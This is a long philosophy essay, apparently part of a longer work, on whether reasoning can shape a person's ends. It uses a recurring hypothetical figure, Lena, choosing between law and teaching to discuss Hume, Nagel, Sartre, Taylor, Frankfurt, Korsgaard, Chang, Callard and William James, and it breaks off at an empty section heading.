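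She can't fully achieve both, because being present requires living at home and security requires a city lawyer's salary. Knowing more about causes won't be enough to decide between them. She could know exactly how much each salary would contribute to the mortgage and still not know whether paying it would be doing right by people she saw twice a year.

Lena can still reason about it. She asks her parents what they need, and considers how each specification fits her other ends, such as her wish to be honest with them and to be well regarded. She also asks whether security appeals to her only because it would let her leave. Then she remembers an aunt who sent money home every month for twenty years and, when she finally visited, found that nobody knew what to say to her. Lena concludes that people cannot do right by a family they no longer know, and decides on presence. She now wants to live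 within an hour of her parents, which she did not clearly want before.

Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, asks how people can avoid specifying their ends arbitrarily when other, possibly conflicting ends bear on each specification. Lena has looked for a specification that fits her other concerns and what her family told her. Requiring this fit rules out some specifications, but another person might have fitted the same concerns together differently.

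### Specifying an end or replacing it

If Lena had decided that doing right by her family meant becoming rich, she would have replaced her end rather than specified it. One difference is that when someone specifies an end, achieving the definite end should normally also achieve the vague one. Presence meets this condition, but becoming rich does not, because she could make a fortune and never send her parents a penny.

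Her later reactions also show which end she is pursuing. Suppose she moves home, eats supper with the family every evening, and quarrels with all of them. If she thinks she is still not doing right by them, she is still pursuing her original end and can use it to criticise her own specification of it. If she is satisfied because she is there every evening, she has begun to pursue presence instead of what it was supposed to achieve.

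A person can also gradually replace an end while trying to specify it. Lena might decide that doing right by her family means making them secure, that making them secure means earning well, and that earning well means becoming a partner in her firm. Each step seems to specify the one before, but eventually she might miss her father's operation for a client's hearing without feeling that she had failed at anything she was trying to do. She therefore has to compare each new version with the original end, not only with the previous version.

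No test of this kind can be exact. Lena was asking whether regular payments from a distant city count as doing right by a family, so she can't answer by checking what her original wish covers. She needs a judgment about what families owe one another. The desire-first philosopher will ask whether this judgment contributes anything or only describes a more definite wish she already had.

### Was the definite desire there all along?

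Since a desire is a disposition, a person can have one without acting on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet still wants a yellow mango when she is asleep, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. So Lena may have desired presence before she thought about it, and her memory of her aunt may only have brought that desire out.

This reply is often correct. People sometimes discover what they want when someone else decides for them and they feel disappointed. If Lena would have rejected security no matter how or when it came up, she probably wanted presence all along, and deliberation only helped her notice.

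One test is whether she would have accepted an incompatible specification equally well. Suppose that, instead of her aunt, she had thought of a neighbour who stayed at home with his parents and sat with them at supper until the bank took the house. If she would then have decided on security with the same conviction, and without any mistake of fact or logic, her earlier wish to do right by her family did not already contain a preference for presence.

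Nobody can run Lena's life twice, but she could spend a week making the best case for security and see whether she still holds her conviction. Researchers could also present the two stories in different orders to many people in her position. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can defend either of two opposite positions more easily than they think, though the participants were explaining answers they believed they had given, not deciding what to want.

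A follower of Hume might respond that Lena had two conditional dispositions, to accept presence after thinking of her aunt and to accept security after thinking of the neighbour. She did, but together these dispositions don't favour either specification. If every reaction she might have to every possible story counts as a desire she already has, then the claim that her desires settle her choices is trivially true, and no experiment could refute it. Dewey made his claim that evaluations produce desires trivial in a similar way when he defined a desire as the result of an evaluation.

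The test also creates a problem for the self-formation view, which seems to fail whatever the result. If Lena's answer depends on which relative or neighbour she happens to remember first, then luck, not judgment, has made her wish definite. If she would reach the same answer in either order, the desire-first philosopher can say that her wish was definite all along.

But a stable answer need not come from a desire Lena already had. Suppose a student has never considered a certain theorem. She does not yet believe it, but because she can recognise a good proof, she would accept it on seeing one, whatever order she read her textbooks in. Similarly, Lena might reliably come to want presence because she can recognise a good reason for it. To distinguish this from an existing wish, we would have to vary the quality of the reasons, as in the imagined experiment with the garden. If she would settle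 on presence even after hearing a bad argument for it, she probably wanted it already. So if a person would accept either of two incompatible specifications, her earlier desires did not settle the matter, but if she would accept only one, they may or may not have.

### Nagel on desires that follow from reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that people can acquire a desire by recognising a reason. He called such a desire motivated, unlike one that simply arises, as hunger does. If Lena goes to her brother because she sees that he needs help, then she wants to help him, and Nagel agreed that nobody can intentionally pursue a goal without wanting it in this sense. But he thought her desire might merely follow from her being moved by her brother's need, in which case it would not explain why his need moved her. He concluded that not every motivated desire has to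 depend on an unmotivated one.

Philippa Foot used Nagel's idea to explain why a man shops today so that he will not be hungry tomorrow. On this view, he does want to avoid hunger tomorrow, but only in the sense that the prospect of hunger moves him. John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy also accepted Nagel's argument, and Dancy at one time extended it to every desire.

In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden thinks that all of them were misled by a bad argument. On his reconstruction, Nagel notices that "she wants to help him" follows from "she acts because she believes that this will help him", and infers that the desire merely follows from the belief and the action and does not cause the action. The inference fails because something can follow logically from a description of an event and still cause that event. If someone has sunburn, it follows from the meaning of the word that the sun shone on her,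 but the sun still caused the burn. Similarly, an existing desire to help her brother might be causing Lena's action even if the desire follows logically from a description of that action.

Pigden is right about this. At most, Nagel's argument shows that one cannot prove Hume's theory merely by pointing out that people always want what they intentionally pursue. It does not show that a belief can produce a new desire without depending on an existing one. Whether this ever happens is partly a causal question, and no existing experiment settles it.

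Piper reaches the same conclusion as Nagel by a different argument. She thinks that people who say "Hello?" when they answer the telephone, or who cross the road when the light is green, act from upbringing and habit and not from any desire. This is plausible if a desire involves feeling pleased at the thought of its object, as it roughly does on her definition, but much less plausible if a desire is only a disposition to act, since the person at the kerb is plainly disposed to cross. Much of the dispute over whether every action requires a desire depends on how one defines desire.

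Nagel also described a middle position, which he did not adopt. On this view, every motive involves a desire, but desires are not simply given to reason in advance, because they are themselves open to rational assessment. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) argues that this view deserves attention. The middle position suits the self-formation view better than Nagel's own does, because Dewey's account requires people's desires to change when they change their minds about what is worth pursuing, but doesn't require them to act without desires.

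### Desire in the background

Suppose Lena decides to go home after hearing that her brother has failed his exams. She thinks, "He is in trouble, and I can help him," not "I want him to be happy, and going home would satisfy that want." In their 1990 article *Backgrounding Desire*, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used this difference to separate two roles a desire might play. It may cause the action from the background, or it may appear in the foreground as one of the considerations from which the person reasons.

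They held that a desire is always in the background but need not be in the foreground, as a premise in the person's reasoning. Sometimes it is in both. If Lena can't concentrate because she keeps longing for the sea, she may reason that a weekend at the coast would end the longing, and then her desire is one of her premises. But her desire to help her brother is not usually a premise. If it were, she would have to believe that his trouble gave her a reason only while she wanted to help, and few sisters believe that.

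The distinction answers a common objection to Hume, that his theory makes people look inward when they ought to look at the world. A Humean can agree that Lena should think about her brother, and add that his trouble can move her only because she cares about him. The distinction also explains why deliberation can feel like an inquiry into what is worth doing even if desires drive every step.

It does less to settle what justifies Lena's decision. Her background desire might be what makes her brother's trouble a reason for her, just as a law makes a signature binding even if the signer never thinks about the law. Or his trouble might be a reason whether or not she cared, and her desire might only enable her to act on it. Her thoughts could be exactly the same in either case.

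### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Smith agrees with Hume that nobody acts without a desire, but he thinks desires can be rationally criticized. In *Reason and Desire*, he points out that rationalists and anti-rationalists agree that norms of rationality govern how people come to desire things, but disagree about what those norms require. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want if she were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If so, Lena could be mistaken about what to want, even if she had correct information and no present desire led her to the right answer.

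Ordinary standards of rationality do not seem strong enough to produce this convergence. In his 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith describes someone who cares more about health than pleasure but eats a dish he knows to be unhealthy because it smells delicious. He acts rationally in one way, since picking up his fork gets him the pleasure he wants, but he fails to act on his desires in proportion to their strength. Other people go wrong because they have false beliefs, respond badly to evidence, or fail to use the self-control they have. Smith observes that none of these standards requires or forbids anyone to want a particular thing for its own sake. If every rational person must share certain intrinsic desires, some further standard has to require them.

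In his earlier work, he had suggested that rational people also try to make their desires systematically justifiable. Suppose Lena wants to help her brother with fractions, a neighbour's daughter with reading, and a client's son with a job application. A general desire that no child should be left behind would explain and support all three desires, so she might reasonably adopt it. She might then notice that she has no wish to help one irritating pupil, and think she ought to.

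Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, denies that rational deliberation must include this search for a system. Even if it must, convergence is doubtful because many systems of desires can fit the same starting points. Lena's three wishes would fit equally well under a general desire to be someone people rely on, and she might extend that desire to the irritating pupil, since he too could come to rely on her. The two general desires would give different results when she could help a child without anyone knowing.

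Different starting points make the problem worse. Each of the four personalities Lena might have developed could be coherent, but so could a ruthless advocate's. Scientists who begin with different theories often come to agree because they have to explain the same observations, but there is no obvious equivalent for desires. Dewey would have suggested the experience of living by them. But that experience can change people so that they come to approve of it, as Lena's ten years in court show.

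Smith can defend a weaker form of convergence, on which fully rational people need not all want to be teachers. They might agree that someone in Lena's position may take either career but must not humiliate a frightened witness. This kind of agreement is possible even if reason does not settle which career to choose, though the case for it would have to rest on something stronger than coherence. But on this version of the theory, Lena would learn only that either career is permissible.

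### What the self-formation view contradicts

The self-formation view is compatible with Hume's claim about motivation. Every action may require a desire, and every new desire may have an earlier one among its causes. Dewey started from native drives and existing habits, so he did not need to posit motives with no earlier source. Lena's decision to live near her family can grow out of her wish to do right by them even if it was not part of that wish at first.

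The self-formation view is also compatible with Williams's condition on reasons. Richardson combines the two, accepting a generalised form of Williams's view while holding that people deliberate about ends. Owen Wingrave may have no reason to enlist, even though Lena can reason her way to something she did not previously want. Someone who believes in external reasons can accept the self-formation view too, because it concerns how reflection affects a person's desires, not whether every reason must start from them.

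It does contradict the claim that reason can only find means to definite ends, which Williams also rejected. It also contradicts the claim that a person's present desires, once she has corrected her beliefs and put her desires in order, always determine what she has most reason to do. Lena's case gives some reason to doubt this second claim. Her wish to do right by her family seems to allow either presence or security, and her other desires might not break the tie.

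A desire-first philosopher can give up that claim without weakening his position much. He can say that when Lena's desires don't decide between the options, neither is better for her, and she may toss a coin. Defenders of the self-formation view have to show what would be wrong with tossing a coin. If adopting a purpose is different from picking one at random, there must be something Lena could get right or wrong in adopting it, even though none of her existing desires decides the matter.

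## On what grounds can a person choose what to become?

If Lena tossed a coin to decide, most people would feel that she had avoided something. To explain what, we have to say what she could have based her choice on instead.

### The dilemma

Whatever she consults, she seems to face the same argument:

1. Lena can choose rationally between the people she might become only if she has a standard for comparing them.
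2. That standard either comes from her present self, meaning the desires, principles and loyalties she already has, or it does not.
3. If it does, her present self has already settled which person she should become. She may discover the answer by thinking, but she does not form anything new.
4. If it does not, nothing about her explains why she should accept this standard and not a different one, so her choice is arbitrary.
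5. Therefore, Lena either forms no new self or forms one arbitrarily.

The third step is too quick. Lena already believes that she must not become someone who humiliates frightened witnesses. This standard, which comes from her present self, rules out becoming a contemptuous advocate but allows her to become either a considerate advocate or a patient teacher. So a person can have standards for a choice without already having the answer. But this only postpones the problem, because the same argument applies to whatever she uses to decide between the remaining two.

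The fourth step assumes that no standard outside Lena's present self has a claim on her. A realist about value would deny this. Philosophers were already arguing about the arbitrary in ethics in the 1930s. The *International Journal of Ethics* published Charner Perry's *The Arbitrary as Basis for Rational Morality* (1933) and six criticisms of it. Everett Hall discussed the subject in *The arbitrary in ethics* (1939) and later defended a realist theory of value. Thompson recalls in *Everett W. Hall* that Hall insisted normative statements have objects even when the things that ought to exist do not. On such a theory, Lena's choice could be judged by a value that nobody chose.

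### Sartre's student

Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people choose what to become without any standard to guide them. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), he argued that a craftsman has the idea of a paper-knife before he makes one, but nobody had an idea of what a human being should be before there were human beings. He thought a person exists first and then defines herself by what she does.

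Sartre's example is a pupil who asked him for advice during the war. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans, and his mother's one consolation was her surviving son. He could try to reach England and join the Free French, though he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way, or end up filling in forms in an office. Or he could stay with his mother, where everything he did would certainly help one person.

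Sartre considered the guides the student might have used. Christian doctrine required him to love his neighbour but did not settle whether he owed more to his mother or to his country. Kant told him to treat people as ends and never as mere means, but if he stayed he would be using the soldiers who fought on his behalf, and if he left he would be using his mother. The student therefore proposed to go by his feelings, and to stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else. Sartre objected that the student could measure that love only by seeing whether he stayed, so it could not help him decide. Other people's advice would not help either, because in choosing an adviser he would more or less choose the advice. Sartre told him only, "You are free, therefore choose."

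If Sartre was right about feelings, Lena cannot judge how strongly she loves her brother before she has acted on that love, which is a problem for the desire-first view. But Sartre exaggerated, because the student had lived with his mother for years and knew what he had already given up for her. Still, small sacrifices may not show whether someone loves another person enough to make a large one. Lena has missed parties for her brother but has never given up a career, and there may not yet be any fact about whether she loves him enough to do so. If there is no such fact, deciding would make her feeling more definite than it was.

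Sartre denied that this made the choice capricious. He pointed out that the student could not avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice, but someone who decides by tossing a coin cannot avoid choosing either. He also held that a person who chooses for himself chooses for everyone, so a man who marries commits all humanity to monogamy. That is hard to believe about careers, because Lena can become a teacher without thinking everyone should.

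Sartre's comparison with painting is more persuasive. Nobody asks beforehand which picture an artist ought to paint, and nobody infers from this that his brushstrokes are random. But a painter can ruin a picture halfway through and know it, so choosing a stroke is not enough to make it a good one. It is not clear what else could make a choice good in Lena's case. Sartre said that we always choose what is better, and that a commander who chooses one of several courses of action realises that it has value only because he chose it.

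### Could an ungrounded choice be a serious one?

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that if choosing gave things their value, Sartre's student could not have faced a dilemma. If the claims of his mother and his country got their force from his choice, he could end his agony by declaring one claim dead. He could also work himself into an agony over whether to get an ice cream. Since he can do neither, Taylor concluded, the claims must have had force before he chose. Cohen (2008), in *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity*, quotes this argument and then defends Sartre against it.

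Cohen replies that Taylor assumes a self that exists before the choice and evaluates the options, whereas for Sartre only an ability to choose exists beforehand. This may be what Sartre thought, but whatever a self is, a mother's despair bears on the student's decision in a way that an ice cream does not, and Cohen's reply doesn't explain why.

Cohen's own position is easier to defend. He accepts that the student did not create the two claims, and that people spend most of their lives acting on ends they already have. A person needs what Cohen calls radical choice only when her reasons on both sides are equally strong, or when she has none. Nothing then determines what she chooses, and Cohen admits that the choice is arbitrary. But he thinks it is still hers and has some value for her, because it came only from her will. People care how their intentional actions turn out, whereas if Cohen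 grabs one brown sock and one black one in the morning, he merely laughs, because he never intended to match them.

But if Lena intentionally tosses a coin and packs for the city when it lands heads, that is her act too, and she will care how it turns out. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, whom Cohen cites, used "picking" to mean selecting between options to which one is indifferent, as a shopper does with identical tins of soup. They suggested that at the deepest level, where the alternatives are most significant, people can only pick. Cohen makes a fair case that people can pick, but he does not show that Lena could do anything better than pick.

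Cohen also explains why one promising alternative fails. Robert Kane, a philosopher who defends free will, observed that a person torn between two options has reasons for each, so she will act for a reason whichever she takes. If Lena goes home, she can truthfully say she did it for her brother. Cohen points out that this reason was no more compelling than her reason for leaving, so it cannot explain why she went home instead of leaving. Her choice would be intelligible, because she could say what was good about it, but not rational in the stronger sense of being better supported than leaving.

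### Putting what matters into words

Taylor thought Lena could do better than just pick, because she already cares about some things regardless of how she happens to feel. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) explains his distinction between weak and strong evaluation. Someone who hesitates between vanilla and strawberry ice cream only has to ask which she feels like, which is weak evaluation. If she sees a child drowning while she eats, she does not compare how much she feels like swimming with how much she feels like finishing the cone. She regards saving the child as worthier, and she would hate to be someone who preferred the ice cream. This strong evaluation uses contrasts such as noble and base, or profound and superficial, and Taylor held that its standards do not get their validity from our desires or choices.

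Lena can therefore consult her sense of what matters, but she may not understand it very well. In his essay *What Is Human Agency?*, Taylor argued that people's sense of what matters is often inarticulate, and that putting it into words partly changes it. Describing a table, by contrast, does not change the table. Yet some descriptions of what matters to a person are more faithful than others, and people can deceive themselves.

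Suppose Lena has always thought of going home as giving up. A friend asks which adults she admires, and she first names her old mathematics teacher, who has never seemed to her to have given up anything. She then tries describing her reluctance to go home as a fear of being ordinary. Described that way, the fear seems rather childish, and her longing for the city weakens. Her wish changed as she found the words for it, so she was not simply reporting it, but she did not invent her teacher's merits either.

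This answers the dilemma if there are standards independent of Lena's desires, which anyone who follows Hume will doubt. In his defence, on Meijer's account, Taylor argues that we cannot give up our strong evaluations the way we give up a taste for vanilla. If someone stopped caring whether people drowned, she could not just say that she did not feel like caring today. The change would strike her as strange and frightening. Taylor concluded that we cannot see ourselves clearly without acknowledging that we value such ends.

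He may be right, but that only shows how deeply we value them. A nobleman might once have felt the same horror at the thought of no longer despising tradesmen. A second-order desire to go on caring would also explain why the prospect of indifference is frightening, without requiring an independent standard.

Piper raises a different problem, which she calls moral paralysis, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She takes Taylor to be saying that an authentic person must re-evaluate her choices for ever and always doubt whether she has done it well enough. But Lena can act on the best description she has while expecting to improve it.

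Lena's more practical difficulty is that she has too many standards. Loyalty to one's family and justice for strangers are both worthy, and she may find an honest description of each that makes her want to devote her life to it. Taylor described the opposite problem. He thought that a person without any framework of strong evaluations would be in an "identity crisis", a name that *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008) suggests may be misleading.

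### What a person cannot help caring about

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, agreed with Taylor that nobody can choose a self without some basis for the choice. In a passage that Cohen quotes, he says that someone with no definite ends would lack the stable tendencies that deliberation requires, and that whatever she chose would be "altogether arbitrary". But Frankfurt looked for the necessary limits on choice in the person's own will, whereas Taylor looked to standards outside it.

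Frankfurt started from second-order desires, such as an unwilling addict's desire not to act on his desire for the drug. Frankfurt said that the addict identifies with this second-order desire, so he acts against his own will when he takes the drug. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, notes that Frankfurt began by asking when people act freely and gradually became more interested in an ideal of psychic health, which Frankfurt called wholeheartedness. A wholehearted person is not divided about which of her desires to identify with.

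A second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should have this authority. Lena might want to be ambitious, then wonder whether she wants to want that, and so on forever. Frankfurt compared someone in this position to a person checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once she has no doubt about the answer. Piper objects that being too tired or unwilling to go on settles nothing, and that one needs a criterion for which final ends are rational. Frankfurt could reply that having no doubt is different from being tired. But his comparison supports Piper more than him, because a sum has a correct answer, and a person who feels sure of hers may be wrong.

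Gary Watson proposed a different way to end the regress. He thought that people can judge their desires by values that come from reason. These are the values they would affirm, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Piper answers that a life is not defensible just because someone calls it defensible.

In his later work, Frankfurt relied less on endorsement and more on what a person cannot help caring about. He imagined a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but then cannot bring herself to do it. She hasn't reconsidered her reasons, and unlike the addict, she doesn't want to be able to overcome her own will. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity. If Lena stood on the platform and found that she could not leave her brother, she would have learned something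 about who she was, and on Frankfurt's view she would need no further standard for her choice.

Frankfurt thus accepts that Lena's present self may determine whether she leaves, and sees nothing wrong with that. But her inability to leave might have a bad source. If her family had told her since she was six that only heartless girls move away, she might be unable to board the train, and might even be glad of it. Frankfurt conceded that people can be wholehearted about wicked things, so he would say only that her reluctance is her own, not that it makes staying good.

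Lena may find that she could easily either board the train or go home. In earlier work, Frankfurt accepted that a person torn between desires can partly constitute herself by making up her mind, because her decision makes one of those desires fully her own, but he did not say how she should decide.

### The standards of a unified agent

Christine Korsgaard, who works in the Kantian tradition, tries to find standards in the activity of choosing itself. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a movement is a person's action only if it comes from her as a whole and not from some impulse within her. To act as a whole, Lena needs a principle for deciding which impulses to follow, and she must be prepared to apply it on other occasions too. Choosing on principle makes her one agent, because if she just followed her strongest impulse at each moment, nothing would distinguish her from a series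 of impulses that shared a body.

Korsgaard argues that a person can make herself, even though it seems that someone must already exist to do the making, because living things do something similar all the time. A giraffe stays a giraffe by eating leaves and turning them into its own tissue, and nobody thinks it must first exist in some other form to do so. In the same way, a person keeps up her identity as a sister or a teacher by acting on the reasons that go with it.

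Korsgaard's standard excludes some of the selves Lena might consider. Suppose she resolves to share her family's life unless something more interesting comes up. She has not adopted a principle, because any passing impulse can seem more interesting. When her brother rings, she will have to decide again who she is. To adopt a principle, she would have to specify what could excuse her, such as illness or a child in danger at school.

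In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch asked why anybody should care about meeting these standards. Suppose acting requires unity, and someone is content to be a "shmagent", who does things much like actions but without that unity. Unless she has a reason to be an agent instead, the fact that agents must be unified gives her no reason to become unified. Defenders of Korsgaard reply that nobody can opt out of agency, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, which is what agents do.

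This is a good reply, but standards that nobody can escape are unlikely to require much. A trial lawyer and a village schoolteacher can both act on principle, and so can a disciplined extortionist. Korsgaard has a further argument, about moral obligation, that would exclude the extortionist. Even if it succeeds, Lena could still choose either of her honest careers.

### Commitments that create reasons

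The contemporary philosopher Ruth Chang thinks people misdescribe choices like Lena's when they say the reasons are equal. Suppose a city firm offers Lena £40,000 a year, and she judges that the post is neither better nor worse than teaching at home. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary would make the firm's post the better choice. But when the firm raises its offer to £40,500, she is as torn as before.

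Let L be the original post, L⁺ the post with the higher salary, and T the teaching job. The argument is then:

- L⁺ is better than L.
- If L and T were equally good, L⁺ would also be better than T.
- L⁺ is not better than T.
- So L and T are not equally good.

Since neither L nor T is better, Chang concludes that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". One could object that one job is better, or that they are equal, and Lena does not know it. A person who cannot tell which of two hills is higher would probably still be unsure if somebody added a bucket of earth to one of them. Chang's argument therefore depends on Lena remaining uncertain even after she has learned everything relevant, which is plausible but hard to check.

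Chang holds that when options are on a par, a person can give herself a new reason for one of them by putting her will behind it. A shopper choosing between identical tins cannot do this. Chang distinguishes these will-based reasons from given reasons, which exist whatever a person wills. If Lena commits herself to her pupils, their progress gives her a new reason to stay, and she may then have most reason to be a teacher. Will-based reasons have a role only when given reasons do not settle the choice, so she could not make it reasonable to humiliate a witness by committing herself to it.

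Many philosophers are suspicious of this idea because people cannot usually create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. If they could, any foolish plan would be justified once someone adopted it. Chang's restriction answers this worry, because the given reasons already count against a foolish plan. The commitment itself is harder for her to explain. Before Lena commits, she has no more reason to commit to teaching than to the law, so her commitment appears as arbitrary as the choice it was supposed to improve. Chang accepts that reasons do not guide the commitment, but she regards it as something Lena does in making herself who she is, not something that happens to her at random. This is close to Cohen's view of the will, though Chang adds an account of what changes after the commitment.

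Scanlon describes a more modest change. He observes that people often have sufficient reason for several careers and adopt one, which he calls "opting". A person who has opted for a career then has reasons to do what it requires. Once Lena has opted for teaching, she has a reason to enrol on a training course, and if she is rational, that will seem to her to be a reason.

The two accounts may differ if the firm rings the next morning to repeat its offer, before Lena has enrolled on anything or told anybody. If she only opted for a plan, she loses very little by opting again. On Chang's view, she already has an extra reason to refuse. But she gave herself that reason and can presumably take it back, so it is doubtful that it could count for much against a good offer. A promise to her brother would be different, because only he could release her from it.

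Chang can reply that real commitments, such as a commitment to a friend, are not so easy to withdraw. That is true, but the difficulty may come from the affection and habit that have grown up around the commitment. If so, affection and habit may explain much of what Chang credits to the will.

### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) sets out a dilemma about self-creation much like Lena's. Callard argues that the dilemma arises when people creating a self make the usual mistake of taking their present values as the standard. She thinks they can look instead to the values of the people they are trying to become, even though they do not fully understand those values yet.

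One of Callard's examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to appreciate classical music. She does not yet hear what is good about a symphony, so she cannot listen for the reasons an experienced listener has. To stay awake, she may promise herself chocolate at the end or think about her grade. But she knows that these are poor reasons, and she would be disappointed if the class never gave her any others. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", or anticipatory, because they appeal to the student as she is now while standing in for a value she will understand only later.

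An aspirant therefore does not take her standard entirely from her present self, nor does she pick it at random. When Lena specified what doing right by her family meant, she tested each new version against her original wish. An aspirant instead expects what she learns to correct the wish she began with. The music student, for example, may have hoped to be soothed by music but may learn to enjoy being unsettled by it.

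One of Scanlon's examples fits this pattern, though he uses it to make a different point. He imagines a husband who is sure that his wife's feelings matter but has to remind himself to consider what she would prefer when he makes plans with other people. Scanlon thinks she could reasonably appreciate the effort and still wish it were unnecessary. If the husband keeps reminding himself because he wants her feelings to occur to him unprompted, he is aspiring to care in a way that he can so far only imitate.

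The music student would not have joined the class without some vague desire to appreciate music, so a defender of the desire-first view is partly right to say that she is simply satisfying that desire. But she cannot judge her progress by the desire, because she still has to learn what would count as appreciating music. She learns this from the music itself and from people who already understand it, and she accepts their corrections even when they go against what she first wanted.

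The more serious objection is that partly grasping a false value can feel just like partly grasping a real one. Recruits to a cult also have a dim sense of something wonderful, trust the people who claim to see it clearly, and expect to understand it later. Afterwards they agree that it was worth it. Similarly, if Lena joined a firm whose partners regarded pity for witnesses as amateurish, she might work hard to lose hers and be proud of her progress.

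Callard's account can't remove this risk, but people can reduce it. A music student can leave the class, compare teachers and ask friends who prefer jazz what they hear in it, whereas cults generally discourage such checks. It also helps to understand a little of a value before committing to the rest. Suppose Lena has spent her Thursday evenings helping at a school. She has noticed that an experienced teacher can tell from a wrong answer what a child was thinking, and once or twice she has done it herself. She doesn't yet know what caring about this for thirty years would be like, but she can base her choice on more than the profession's reputation.

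Callard also thinks that people usually become someone new gradually, by working at it, rather than through a single decision. If she is right, Lena began to choose on those Thursdays, and the day she has to answer the firm's letter matters less than it seems.

### What Lena could get wrong

Suppose Lena goes home, and a friend asks why she did not take the job in the city. If she replies that she found she could not leave her brother, she gives Frankfurt's answer, and she has discovered the self she already had rather than formed a new one. If she says that she just chose, as Sartre told his student to do, her friend can understand the choice, because the friend sees the good in teaching, but still does not know why Lena preferred it. Korsgaard and Chang cannot give her a better answer about the moment of choice, but they can explain why she should stand by it when the firm calls again next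 year.

She can claim that the choice itself was rational if, as Taylor recommends, she found a more honest description of what she cares about, and it favoured going home. She can also claim this if she learned something worthwhile on her Thursdays but not during her summer in a law office. In both cases her thinking would have helped to form her, because it changed what she wanted. However, both claims assume that some descriptions are truer and some lessons more worth learning, whatever she wants. Taylor and Callard make that assumption attractive, but they do not prove it to someone who thinks all value comes from desire.

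Lena may also find that both descriptions are honest and both lessons are worth learning. She will then have to pick, and this last step is arbitrary, as the dilemma holds. But that does not make the self she forms arbitrary. A composer with two good endings for a quartet may have no reason to prefer either, but not just any ending would do. Lena's standards can rule out the bully, the fraud and the sister who is always about to visit, even if they give her no reason to prefer the advocate or the teacher.

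She could therefore let a coin toss settle a small part of the decision. She would not learn from it that her description of home was unfair, or what the teacher hears in a wrong answer. The toss also could not commit her to the result. If it sent her to the city and she spent the next ten years looking up trains home, she would have a lawyer's job without having become the advocate she had imagined. But if she has thought carefully, has two good lives left to choose between, and is ready to stand by whichever comes up, there is nothing wrong with tossing a coin.

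## Do moral conclusions depend on the interests people already have?

Lena can safely toss a coin between two good lives because she has already ruled out some bad ones, such as the life of an advocate who humiliates frightened witnesses. The witnesses would have a complaint even if Lena enjoyed that life, though she might have ruled it out simply because she would hate it. Several philosophers have tried to base morality on such complaints. They start from desires, as Hobbes did, and ask what follows when many people's desires interact.

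### James on claims

James argued in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891) that nothing could be good or bad in a world without feeling. He imagined a universe of only physical facts, with no God and no spectator, and saw no sense in calling one state of it better than another. If a single conscious being appears there, James thought, whatever he feels to be good is good, because nobody else has an opinion. In this "moral solitude", as James called it, the being can be troubled by conflicts among his own ideals, but he can't be wrong about them. When a second thinker arrives, the same thing may be good for one and bad for the other, and if they ignore each other, neither view is more correct.

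James held that every claim someone makes creates some obligation, and that there is no obligation without a claim. He challenges the reader to take any demand, however slight, from any creature, however weak, and prove that nobody ought to satisfy it. The only proof he would accept is a conflicting demand from another creature. So if the witness wants Lena to stop sneering, Lena has some obligation to stop, whether or not she cares. Her client's wish to win also creates an obligation, and she has to weigh the two.

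This shifts the burden of proof without proving much. Suppose a man in the public gallery wants to see the witness cry. His wish arguably has no claim on Lena, even before the witness objects, but James has to count it and rely on the other demands to outweigh it. That works with one man, but the wishes of an arena full of spectators might outweigh those of a single victim.

James himself gave an example of the problem. He imagined that millions of people could be permanently happy if one lost soul far away led a life of lonely torture, and he thought we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to accept such a bargain. He meant to show that moral feelings don't all come from associations with pleasure, but the example counts against his own theory. He could reply that people's revulsion is also a demand, and perhaps a strong one. But then the bargain would become acceptable if somebody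 trained the millions not to feel revulsion.

James knew that people can't satisfy every demand, since they can't, for example, spend their money and also grow rich. He therefore told the philosopher to satisfy as many demands as possible and to prefer the ideals that destroy the fewest others. No one can work out which ideals these are by reasoning alone. James favored custom by default, because he regarded history as a long experiment in which slavery and judicial torture had given way to people's complaints. But every set of rules still represses somebody, so anyone may break a rule in the hope of a more inclusive order, at his own risk. If he has made a bad mistake, he will soon learn of it from "the cries of the wounded."

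### Demands that do not exist yet

James's theory of obligation is hard to combine with his earlier view that people sometimes choose their characters, because such a choice changes which demands there are to count. He expressed his rule both as satisfying the most demands and as leaving the least dissatisfaction. These are equivalent while the demands stay fixed. If there are 10 equally strong demands, each additional one satisfied leaves one fewer unsatisfied. But suppose Lena could become an advocate or a teacher. As an advocate she would make 10 demands, 8 of which would be met, while as a teacher she would make only 6, all of which would be met. If other people's demands are the same either way, the first version of the rule favours advocacy, by 8 met demands to 6, and the second favours teaching, by 0 unmet demands to 2. Lena can't use either version to work out how many demands she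 ought to have. She could count only the demands she makes now, but those may fit either career.

James returned to his earlier view in the 1891 essay, where he wrote that the higher ideals look less like effects of past experience than like causes of future experience. He added at the end that when someone chooses between good and evil, her character is on trial, and that any philosophy she appeals to only reveals more of it. So people who act help to create the demands that the philosopher takes as given.

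James's theory therefore works better if we limit it to what people owe one another. The witness will object to humiliation whichever career Lena has prepared for, so the witness's claim doesn't depend on what kind of person Lena becomes.

### Harmony and bargaining

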